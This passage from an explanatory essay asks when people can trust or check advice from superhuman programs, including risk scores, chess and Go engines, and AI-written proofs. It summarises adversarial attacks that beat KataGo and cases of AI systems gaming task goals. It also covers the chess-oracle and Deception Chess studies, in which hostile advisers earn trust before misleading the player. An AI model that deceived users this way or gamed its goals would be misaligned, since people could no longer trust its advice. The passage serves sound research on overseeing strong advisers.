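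Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the model's help and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval runs from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, so neither is strong evidence that the model changed outcomes. Most patients in both groups did well, so even if the model improved diagnosis, the benefit could be hard to see in the outcomes. The trial found no sign that the model did harm.

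The steadiest benefit comes from simpler advice. According to Knowable Magazine, an analysis of 43 clinical trials found that doctors detect more polyps in colonoscopies with AI assistance. The program marks a spot on the screen and the doctor looks at it. She can easily reject a false alarm because she can see whether anything is there, whereas nobody can check a predicted probability by looking. This gain applies while the AI is on, so it doesn't contradict the possible loss of skill among the Polish doctors once it was off.

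### Whether experts overrule more wisely

The students gained 45 percentage points and Goh's doctors gained two, but the two groups had different cases and different models. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared experienced and inexperienced people on the same task. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 members of the public received brief training, then judged whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. Praise counted as effective if it named what the pupil did and credited effort rather than talent.

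In each set of 20 judgements, the AI was right 16 times, or 80 per cent. Without its help, the tutors got 70 per cent right and the public 71 per cent. When they saw its verdict without an explanation, the tutors got 70 per cent right and the public 74 per cent. Both groups still did worse than the AI, and the tutors gained almost nothing from its help.

The reported averages allow an estimate of how often each group overruled the AI:

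| | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the AI's verdicts overruled | 23 per cent | 16 per cent |
| Share of overrides that were right | 29 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Accuracy with the AI | 70 per cent | 74 per cent |

The tutors caught more of the AI's mistakes than the public did, but they also rejected more of its correct verdicts. About three in ten overrides were right in both groups, far short of the half needed to break even, so the tutors, who overrode more often, lost more.

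The AI also made its mistakes on questions that people found hard. Without its help, tutors were wrong about half the time on those questions and about a quarter of the time on the others. Tutors were therefore least reliable on the questions where overriding the AI was most valuable.

These tutors were in their late teens and twenties, and without the AI they were no better at the task than the public, so they may not have been experts in the way a senior radiologist is. Their results fit the finding that experts discount advice from algorithms more than lay people do, but don't show that real expertise makes people worse at overruling. The best judges in the bail study overrode the score as often as the others and still did better than it.

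### Adjusting a forecast

Forecasting is a cleaner test than bail or hiring, because next month's inflation or the result of an election becomes known whatever the forecaster predicted. People can also adjust a machine's forecast slightly instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Whether the adjustment helps depends on its size as well as its direction.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

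(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on the forecast, so an adjustment helps only if the true probability is closer to the new figure than to the old one. Suppose the machine gives 70 per cent and the forecaster raises it to 80. If the true probability is 80, she improves the expected score by 0.01. If it is 70, she worsens it by the same amount. If it is 75, the expected score stays the same, even though she was right that the machine's figure was too low.

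Someone who moves forecasts up or down by ten points for reasons unrelated to the outcome worsens the expected score by 0.01 each time, however good the machine is. A forecaster therefore has to avoid adding such noise as well as find information. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a large, government-funded forecasting tournament in which the best forecasters distinguished signal from noise better than typical ones did. Efforts to improve forecasts in that tournament worked mainly by reducing noise, and did less to add information or remove bias.

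This resembles the difference between the stronger and weaker judges. But the people in the tournament made their own forecasts rather than correcting a machine's, so their record doesn't show whether people can improve on a current AI forecaster, or how often they would try. A forecaster can find out whether she improves on the machine by recording its figure, her own figure and her reason for the change, then scoring both figures when the answer is known, which will give her the complete record that the judge lacks.

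### Reasons for discretion other than accuracy

A risk score can rank defendants by how likely they are to fail, but people have to decide how many more failures to accept in exchange for jailing fewer defendants. Of every 100 defendants, the city's judges released about 83. The estimates of Angelova and colleagues imply that releasing the other 17 as well would have led to about 1.5 more failures. Whether that is acceptable is a moral and political question. If nobody else answers it, the score's designers do when they choose the level of risk at which it recommends jail.

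This is a good argument for letting people set the aim, but a weaker one for letting them overrule the score case by case. The judges' own release rates ranged from just over 70 per cent to more than 95 per cent, so whether a defendant was released could depend on which judge was on duty that night. A legislature or court could set the release rate openly and apply it to everyone.

Having a different aim doesn't excuse poor predictions either. The same estimates suggest that a court following the score's ranking could have released about 90 per cent of defendants with no more failures than the judges had when they released 83 per cent. A judge who values liberty more than the designers do could therefore release more people and still use the ranking to choose them.

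Angelova and colleagues also found little sign that judges in this court gave up accuracy for racial fairness. They compared release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to fail. Only about a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the score would have produced, and the more accurate judges tended to be fairer.

In bail cases, that city's law tells judges to consider only the risk of failure, so a mistake is fairly easy to define. But in sentencing, judges may pursue several aims at once. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a longer sentence than the score suggests may be punishing a serious crime, and the score doesn't measure how much punishment the crime deserves. As the number of legitimate aims grows, a machine's accuracy on one of them becomes weaker evidence that an override was wrong.

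The other main argument is that someone who has to answer for a decision should also have the power to make it. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against her decision, and in some places voters can remove her, but none of this is possible with a score.

But a recommendation can change how responsible the judge feels. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the risk predictions stayed the same. Albright found that a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She argues that judges expected less blame for mistakes because they could point to the recommendation if a released defendant committed a crime. Some of the blame then moves to a program that nobody can hold to account, even though the judge still signs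 the order.

Public pressure doesn't necessarily make judges use the advice better either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but they soon returned to their old habits. Failure rates hardly changed, so the extra detentions brought little safety.

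People may also value being heard before a decision is made, whatever the effect on accuracy. In the city with the 62 judges, hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, and judges generally made up their minds beforehand from a written report, so keeping a human in charge gave defendants little of that benefit. To provide it, a court would have to give judges time to ask questions. It could also require judges to justify every override in writing by naming a fact the score leaves out. Defendants could challenge these reasons on appeal, and after a few years researchers could check which kinds of reason had been worth acting on.

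## Where superhuman programs err and which checks reveal it

When the club player disagrees with a much stronger program, the program is usually right. To spot its errors, she needs a check she can run even when she can't find the right answer herself. Strong programs go wrong in several ways, and a check that exposes one kind of error may miss the others.

### Blocked positions

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an online essay, describes a position that Stockfish scored as clearly winning for White, although someone who has just learned the rules can see that the game will be a draw. White has extra pieces but can't use them to win. White can move the rooks freely, but Black never has to capture them and can move the king back and forth for the rest of the game. Chess players call such a defence a fortress.

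The evaluation stays high because White still has the extra pieces wherever the engine's search stops. The game will end in a draw under the 50-move rule, which allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but at first that draw is too far ahead for the search to reach.

The club player can expose the error by playing the position out, letting Stockfish choose White's moves and moving Black's king herself. If White is really winning, sooner or later a pawn should advance, a piece should be captured or Black's king should run out of safe squares. In a fortress, nothing changes for dozens of moves, and then Stockfish's evaluation falls to zero once its search reaches the draw.

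This takes little skill, because Stockfish supplies the attack, but it isn't proof. Some winning plans are slow: Edwards needed 37 moves to get one pawn to advance one square. An engine that rates twenty moves as equally winning may also keep missing the one that breaks through. So she should try more than once, give the engine extra time at a few points and test every pawn advance White has.

Fortresses also arise in games between engines. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress from a lost position against Stockfish and drew. Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. A score of +3 normally means a winning chance of over 99 per cent.

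Small changes to a blocked position can decide whether an engine evaluates it correctly. In one such position, named after the physicist Roger Penrose, White has only a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks and three bishops. Black's queen and rooks are stuck behind pawns and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Stockfish rated the position even worse for White when the king stood in the centre, although it was still a draw. Stockfish correctly evaluated a version with three bishops on each side as a draw. A correct evaluation of one blocked position is therefore weak evidence that the engine will evaluate another correctly.

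Those tests used older versions. Stockfish's developers say version 18 evaluates fortresses "significantly better" than its predecessors, but they don't claim to have eliminated the error, and their announcement gives no test results. The announcement of Stockfish 19 doesn't mention fortresses. Without an independent test of either version, a player should assume that the error can still occur and check a suspicious position by playing it out.

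According to a comment under the essay, fixing the fault was not a priority because fortresses are rare in the games used to test Stockfish. Every change has to pass a long series of test games between versions of the engine, and code to detect fortresses had not added enough strength in them to justify the extra complexity.

### Two answers that contradict each other

A player who can't judge an evaluation may still notice that two evaluations are incompatible. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into tests that need only the rules of chess. Three of them work in ordinary positions:

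- Swap the two sides' pieces, mirror the board and change whose turn it is. The player to move should have the same chances as before.
- When a player has only one legal move, play it. The evaluation should stay the same, because there was no choice to make.
- Play the move the engine recommends. The evaluation should hardly change, because it already assumed the best move.

The researchers ran each test on 400,000 positions from recorded games, using Leela at a fast but still superhuman setting. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Playing Leela's recommended move changed its evaluation by more than 0.05 in 19.5 per cent of positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.03 per cent, or about 120 positions. Forced moves changed the evaluation by more than 0.5 in about 0.01 per cent of positions, and swapping sides almost never did. In one position from a master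 game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. That move gave White a chance to force checkmate, and after it was played Leela's estimate for Black fell to zero.

A contradiction shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, but not which one. The next step is to give the engine more time on both positions. In the experiment, eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

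Passing the tests proves much less, because they catch only mistakes that a program makes inconsistently. A program that scored every position as level would pass them all. Stockfish can also pass when it wrongly scores a fortress as winning for White, because after the colours are swapped it will score the position as winning for Black.

Consistency checks can also help where nobody will ever see the right answer. If a forecasting program gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant bail after they had added crimes to the suspect's record, a fault that a court could find without releasing anyone.

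### Weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find

By 2022 KataGo was far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents solely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). These opponents won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat them. The most successful method led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not detect the danger until the opponent captured the ring. Human experts learned the method and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

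This weakness had not shown in KataGo's high average strength, because ordinary opponents don't aim for such positions. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern appears in one ordinary game in 10,000. Against equal opponents, the program scores half a point less per 10,000 games. That lowers its rating by about 0.03 points, which is too little for any rating list to detect, but an opponent who can produce the pattern at will wins nearly every game.

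More search didn't remove the weakness either. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of its games when it examined ten million positions before each move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. For one, KataGo's developer had added positions with the dangerous pattern to the program's training. This stopped the original opponent, but a newly trained opponent beat the strengthened May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo searched heavily.

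Tseng and colleagues also trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when the defender searched heavily. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched lightly and 4 per cent when it searched eight times as much. Finally, they built a program with a different type of neural network, which played at about the level of the best humans but lost 78 per cent of games to an opponent trained against it.

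The defences therefore made KataGo harder to exploit but did not make it safe. The newest version tested dates from May 2024, so the experiments don't show how well a current version would resist attack.

Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack. A weaker player using KataGo's advice can therefore check for this one danger by counting how many moves the opponent needs to capture the ring. To find an unknown weakness, someone has to deliberately try to make the program fail. The known weakness hardly matters to a Go player studying ordinary games, but it matters a good deal if her opponent has read about it.

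### Asking a second program

A player who checked KataGo's advice with another strong Go program might have had the mistake confirmed, because the ring attack also worked against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and others. Changing the type of network didn't fix the weakness, so even programs that differ inside can share it. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the programs' shared training method, in which a program learns by playing only against itself.

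As with human advisers, agreement between two programs is weaker evidence the more their errors overlap. Suppose each program is right on about 95 per cent of questions with two possible answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of questions, and when they agree, they are wrong about once in 360 times. If the second program shares 80 per cent of the first one's errors, then when they agree, they are wrong about once in 25 times, which is hardly better than one program alone, at once in 20.

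Leela's drawn game shows that a second chess program can help with fortresses, since Leela held a position that Stockfish scored as lost for Leela. But according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, Leela does no better than Stockfish on the kind of position the paper describes. Both reports may be right, because they concern different positions and probably different Leela networks. The club player can find out which applies to her own software by giving the second program a few positions that Stockfish gets wrong and whose answers she knows. If it fails on them too, its agreement with Stockfish about blocked positions is very weak evidence that Stockfish is right.

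People also have to use the second opinion well. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked online participants to use advice from an AI to decide whether film reviews were positive or negative. When participants always saw a second opinion, they accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. It made no difference whether the second opinion supposedly came from a person or another AI.

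In another experiment, participants could choose when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often. This comparison left out people who never asked, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone in randomly assigned groups. Still, it makes sense to ask only when something seems wrong, because a second adviser who comments on every move will often object to a good one.

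### The wrong rules or the wrong goal

Wang and colleagues' first successful opponent against KataGo exploited a scoring rule. A game of Go ends when both players pass. In club games the players then usually agree which stones are hopelessly lost and remove them, but the computer rules in this experiment counted every stone left on the board. The opponent left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the opponent passed too. The territory didn't count because the stray stones were still in it. This opponent beat KataGo in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search.

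KataGo had trained under those rules, so passing was a real mistake. In a club game the same pass might have been fine. So a player who asks for advice should compare the program's settings with the rules of her own game. In chess she should also check whose turn it is, whether each side may still castle, and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and she can do all this even if she is a beginner.

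Software catches some input errors. Stockfish 19 checks the positions it receives more strictly than earlier versions did, and stops with an error message if a position fails. But if a player leaves out a pawn and the position is still legal, the engine can't detect the mistake.

Lange's advice to reconsider deference outside a system's proven domain is sound, but a user has to notice that she has left that domain, which can happen even when the rules haven't changed. She should hesitate to trust a chess engine when pawns are locked across the whole board, when the position is a composed puzzle with five bishops, or when the game is an unusual variant, because few such positions occur in the games used to calculate the engine's rating.

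A program may also pursue the wrong goal very well. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised researchers, including some in which the system satisfied the letter of a task but missed its point. One system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game because they counted as success. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that is told to reduce visible clutter and puts things under the table.

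Suppose the club player needs only a draw on Saturday to win the tournament. The pawn sacrifice gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning the game, 10 of drawing and 40 of losing. The queen exchange gives her 5, 80 and 15. The sacrifice has the higher expected score, 0.55 against 0.45, but it gives her only a 60 per cent chance of winning the tournament, compared with 85 for the exchange. She can guard against this error by writing down what she wants from the game before she looks at the advice, then asking whether a move could score well and still not get her that result.

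### Testing stated confidence

If an engine gives White a 75 per cent chance of winning and White loses, that one game doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, but a long record of games can show that the engine's estimates are unreliable. An adviser is calibrated if events it gives a 75 per cent chance happen about 75 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it gives. Stockfish's evaluations can be tested in the same way because, since version 15.1, +1 has stood for a particular likelihood of winning instead of the value of one pawn.

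The player sorts past cases by the stated chance and counts what happened. This invented record covers 120 games, with one position from each:

| Average stated chance that White wins | Positions | Expected wins | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 per cent | 40 | 22 | 21 |
| 75 per cent | 40 | 30 | 28 |
| 95 per cent | 40 | 38 | 31 |

The small shortfalls in the upper rows could easily be due to chance. In the bottom row, the program's figures predicted two failures and there were nine. A calibrated program would do that badly in only about one in 8,000 such records. Until she has more data, the player should read the program's 95 per cent as nearer 78 per cent.

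Positions from the same game share a result, so twenty positions from one game are not twenty independent tests. Very high confidence also takes a lot of data to confirm. A program that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 cases without a failure.

To test an engine's estimates of winning chances against game results, the tester must choose games that suit the purpose of the test. An estimate may be right for strong players but much too high for players rated 1600, who often fail to win from a winning position. Results from 1600-rated players' games would show a club player at that level how to interpret the estimate for her own games, but they wouldn't show that the engine had misjudged the positions.

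A program can be well calibrated overall but unreliable in one type of position. Suppose it gives White a 99 per cent chance of winning in each of 1,000 positions, and White fails to win ten of them. The program looks perfectly calibrated. But if the sample includes twelve fortresses and all ten failures are among them, the program's confidence in fortresses is worthless. A player should therefore also check its record separately for each type of position.

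A program can be calibrated and still give useless advice. If White wins 38 per cent of all games, a program that gives White a 38 per cent chance in every position is calibrated, but its estimates don't help the player distinguish good positions from bad ones. A program that could distinguish them would get a better Brier score.

### Verifying an answer without understanding it

A weaker player can verify some answers completely. Suppose Stockfish reports that White can force checkmate in three moves. Recent versions show a full line ending in mate, but that line contains only one defence. To verify the claim, the player has to try every legal reply by Black and confirm that White can still mate within three moves.

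Black replies twice before the final move. If White gives check each time and Black always has three legal replies, she has nine lines to examine. If White begins with quiet moves and Black has thirty replies each time, there are 900. A simple program that knows only the rules could examine those lines for her. She doesn't have to understand why the attack works.

Endgame tables give the result of every position with a small number of pieces. Their makers start from all possible checkmates and work backwards. Each entry must agree with the entries for positions one move away. A winning position needs at least one move that leaves the opponent lost, and every move from a lost position must leave the opponent winning. Some wins take hundreds of moves that no human can explain.

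Even these answers depend on the rules. Some table wins go so long without a capture or pawn move that the 50-move rule would make them draws. They count as wins only where that rule doesn't apply, as in some correspondence games.

Mathematicians have a similar tool in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A person can run the check without being able to follow the argument. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten long-standing problems, along with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files did not contain "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. Anyone who can search a file can look for that word. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

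OpenAI's next large release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some of the proofs that hadn't been verified in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

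For most readers, the Lean file matters more than the quality of the prose. Without one, they need an expert, and experts are few and slow. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

Another language model is a poor substitute for such an expert. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol labeled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". The model may have found a real fault or failed to follow a correct argument, and a reader who can't follow the argument can't tell which.

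OpenAI's selection of results also makes it hard to judge the model by its record. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the manuscripts it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often the model's claims of success are right.

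A Lean check shows that a formal statement follows from formal assumptions, but a person must still confirm that the statement captures what mathematicians wanted to know. Similarly, if someone enters a chess position with a rook on the wrong square, a program can correctly verify a forced mate that doesn't exist in the real game.

The text that accompanies a verified proof may be wrong too. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution. If so, the theorem is true, but anyone who studies the paper to learn why is reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

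### Explanations as evidence that advice is right

Most advice comes with an explanation instead of a proof. An explanation can help people catch mistakes if checking it takes much less effort than solving the problem. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes but did in hard ones, where explanations that were easier to follow reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a right answer earned them more money.

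The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. Solving a hard maze alone takes a long time, but checking whether a marked route runs into a wall takes seconds. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. That may be one reason explanations made no difference on average in the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled.

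A club player can check an engine's best line by playing through it and trying the obvious alternatives if it ends in checkmate or wins a rook. But when the line leads only to another evaluation, she can't judge that evaluation any more than she could the first.

Some explanations of an AI's advice only raise confidence in it. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 300 participants judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the students. It explained each prediction, right or wrong, by listing the three facts that best supported it. These explanations raised participants' reported trust only when participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's.

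Having participants answer first did not reduce over-reliance and may have increased it, contrary to the research cited by He and colleagues. Participants' stated trust was only weakly related to how often they followed the advice. An explanation that lists only points in favour of an answer can hardly help anyone notice that the answer is wrong.

Many language models now display what looks like their reasoning before or beside the answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this text encourages users to see the system as a thinking expert and defer to it. It cites research showing that the displayed steps don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The paper doesn't test its argument experimentally, and it accepts that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference.

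The recommendation to actively discourage people from asking models for reasons seems too strong for chess. If the reason a chatbot gives for a move is that it attacks the king and a rook at once, the player can check that on the board. The claim is useful even if it had nothing to do with how the model chose the move. She can't check a claim like "White gets lasting pressure" in the same way.

How well a program explains its moves is also an unreliable sign of how well it plays. QUEEN, the program that explains its moves in English, plays much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but received lower marks for its explanations.

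### Advice that no available check covers

Suppose Stockfish rates one quiet move a fifth of a pawn above another in an ordinary middlegame. The position isn't blocked, Stockfish has the right rules and goal, its evaluations don't contradict each other, and Leela gives the same move. Playing the line out leads to another quiet position with nearly the same score. The club player has found no sign of an error, but no check available to her can verify that the move is best.

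She can only rely on how well the engine has done in similar positions. That record makes the move a good bet, unless someone has set the program up to mislead her. If the two moves are really that close, choosing the worse one will make little difference.

Other advice that can't be verified can do more harm. A coach who tells a player to spend a year on endgames can't show her how the year would have gone otherwise. The same problem applies to a recommendation, based on a risk score, to jail a particular defendant. A judge may have an estimate of how good such recommendations are on average, but can't tell from it whether this one is right.

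Secrecy can stop people from checking advice even when a check might exist. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until they release it, other mathematicians can't check any of its steps and can judge it only by OpenAI's record.

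## When the adviser may want the player to lose

When the club player can't check a move, Stockfish's record is a good reason to play it, provided the program shows her the move it rates highest. She can safely assume this of an engine she installed herself, but less safely of a person or a program that someone else controls.

Suppose that on Thursday a clubmate rated 2300 offers her an improvement on the pawn sacrifice. His rating shows that he can judge the line far better than she can, but he shares a flat with her opponent and may not want her to win. Competence and good will are separate grounds for trust, and a rating is evidence only of competence, because a friendly adviser and a hostile one of equal strength have the same rating.

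Strength also makes a hostile adviser more dangerous, since a weak one will sometimes recommend a good move by mistake. Take questions with two possible answers, and an adviser who can identify the right one 95 per cent of the time. If he is friendly he passes it on, and if he is hostile he gives the other. Where q is the probability that he is friendly, his advice is right with probability

0.95q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.9q

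A player who is right 65 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the adviser's, should follow his advice only if q is above two thirds. If q is below one third, she should do the opposite of what he says. Between those values, she should trust her own judgment. Chess is harder because a move has no opposite. If she learns that one of thirty legal moves is bad, she still has 29 to choose from. A clever enemy would also tell the truth some of the time.

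### The chess oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed building superhuman chess advisers, some designed to help the player win and others designed to make the player lose. The aim was to prepare for "oracles", future AI systems that people might restrict to answering questions and whose aims people might not know. Chess programs are already far stronger than their users, so chess offers a harmless way to practise dealing with such systems.

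In this design, a player receives one oracle for the whole game. The oracle is randomly either friendly and wants the player to win, or hostile and wants the player to lose. The player knows the probability of each type but not which one they have, and a hostile oracle is likely enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it. Before each move, the oracle may send a message containing a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

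At first the player would also be a program, so that all sides could learn from millions of games. The opponent would train separately and know nothing about oracles. To see whether the advice had any effect, the researchers would have the player choose a move before hearing it, then keep that move or switch to a recommended one. They most wanted to find how low the chance of a friendly oracle could fall before the player would do better to ignore the advice. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent. Once the oracles were trained, humans would replace the program as players. The paper describes this plan but reports no experiment.

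It is difficult for the hostile oracle to make the player lose. If it recommends an obvious blunder, the player stops listening. It has to steer the game towards positions where a move looks good but turns out badly several moves later, which requires predicting what will look good to a human. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player may discover the trap in time. The good moves the oracle recommends to win her trust may also give her a position she can win without help.

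The best move sometimes looks absurd to a human, so even a friendly oracle may have to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player will believe in. Telling the player that it is friendly wouldn't help, because a hostile oracle would say the same thing.

### When good advice proves good will

Good advice shows that an adviser is friendly only if a hostile adviser would not have given it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player opens two of many doors in turn and hears a suggestion before each. One door hides £100, another £10, and the rest nothing (the amounts are invented for this example). A friendly adviser names the £100 door first. A hostile one won't do the same, because that would mean giving her £100 for the chance to keep her from winning £10. If the first suggestion leads her to the £100, she can trust the second.

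Now suppose one of the doors costs her £1,000 if she opens it second. A hostile adviser will give her £100 to gain her trust and then send her to that door. Finding the £100 is no longer a reason to trust the adviser, so she should ignore the second suggestion.

Chess is closer to the game with the trap, since one bad move can lose a game after thirty good ones. Her clubmate could give her sound advice for a year and save the bad line for the tournament that matters to his flatmate. She has better evidence of his good will if he has already passed up a chance to do serious harm, such as in an earlier deciding game against the same opponent.

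When a player's position is almost certainly lost, she can reasonably take advice even from a probable enemy because, as Miller and colleagues point out, she has little left to lose.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023, users of the online forum LessWrong tried a version of this with people. A weak chess player faced a stronger opponent and took advice from three advisers, all stronger than both players. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted the player to lose. None of them could use a chess engine. The organiser, who writes as Zane, was the honest adviser in the first game and described that game in *Deception Chess* (2023).

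The player, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the American rating scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. If those estimates are right, Alex would score about one point in eleven games without help.

The two liars, Aphyer and Adam, began by recommending good opening moves to avoid suspicion. At move 17, Adam proposed a pawn advance that was White's first big mistake. Nobody objected much, but Alex noted whose idea it was. Four moves later, Zane wanted to put the queen on an active square. Aphyer warned that the queen could get trapped there and suggested that Zane was plotting to help Black. Aphyer had made up the danger, but Alex believed him and played a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, so the lie had kept Alex from playing a move that might have lost the game.

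Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn move that led to a simple winning endgame. The move looked like a sacrifice, and everyone distrusted it. By then the opposing program was giving away material, and Alex won anyway. When asked afterwards who the honest adviser was, he named Aphyer, with 70 per cent confidence.

Alex had mostly judged the moves instead of the people. He avoided positions that looked risky and gave extra weight to a move when all three advisers agreed on it. He could recognize many of their good suggestions even though he wouldn't have found them himself. But the liars had also helped him, because Aphyer had planned to earn trust first and betray it later. Aphyer thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough.

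In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and the advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. Max sometimes misread the notation and played a move nobody had suggested. At move 22, Blake, a lying adviser, told him to capture a rook with his knight. Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a terrible blunder. Max was running short of time and captured at once. White took his queen on the next move and checkmated him eleven moves later.

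Max said afterwards that he had been sure Blake was lying. When he learned that there had been two liars instead of one, he correctly named the other with 90 per cent confidence. Knowing who was lying hadn't helped him when he needed to look at the board, and he lost. Alex won despite misidentifying the honest adviser.

Zane later said that he never got beyond organising these two games. Two games with different players, advisers and opponents can support only hypotheses. One is that a weak player can judge recommended moves more easily than he can identify liars. Another is that being able to judge moves stops protecting him as the gap in skill between him and his advisers grows. Max could follow lines of only a move or two, so his advisers had to argue from general principles, which a liar can appeal to as easily as an honest adviser can. Zane doubted that a novice advised by players of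 Carlsen's strength would succeed as Alex did.

An adviser can deceive a player without saying anything false. Chris Land, a FIDE Master (two titles below grandmaster), commented that a deceptive adviser could recommend a weak move over weaker ones and never mention the strong one. When he shows students a position and asks which of three moves is best, they compare the three and overlook a checkmate in one that he left off the list. A player with a suspect adviser should therefore look for moves that nobody has mentioned.

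Land also noted that against a reasonably strong opponent, almost any human advice looks deceptive. An honest adviser who makes a mistake or recommends a strange but excellent move is hard to tell from a saboteur. After the first game, Zane wondered whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked suspicious, the same problem the friendly oracle faces.

### Readers who questioned the advisers

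Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, gave forum readers a shorter test. He wrote both sides of an argument about a move between two chess advisers, one truthful and one deceptive. For the first position, readers saw the finished argument. A player rated 2100 on the American scale preferred the deceptive adviser's move and called part of the honest argument nonsense. Preferring that move was a small error, because both moves left Black better.

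The second position was a fairer test, because the honest adviser's move was worth +2 and the deceptive one's −2. Readers could question both advisers. One reader, who gave his Chess.com rating as about 1450, asked several questions and bluffed that he would ignore them both. He then chose the blunder, 75 per cent confident that the adviser recommending it was honest. He had asked about several replies to the move but not about the pawn capture that refuted it, and he hadn't asked the honest adviser to criticize the other's analysis. Even after seeing the engine's answer, he couldn't tell why Black was winning six moves later.

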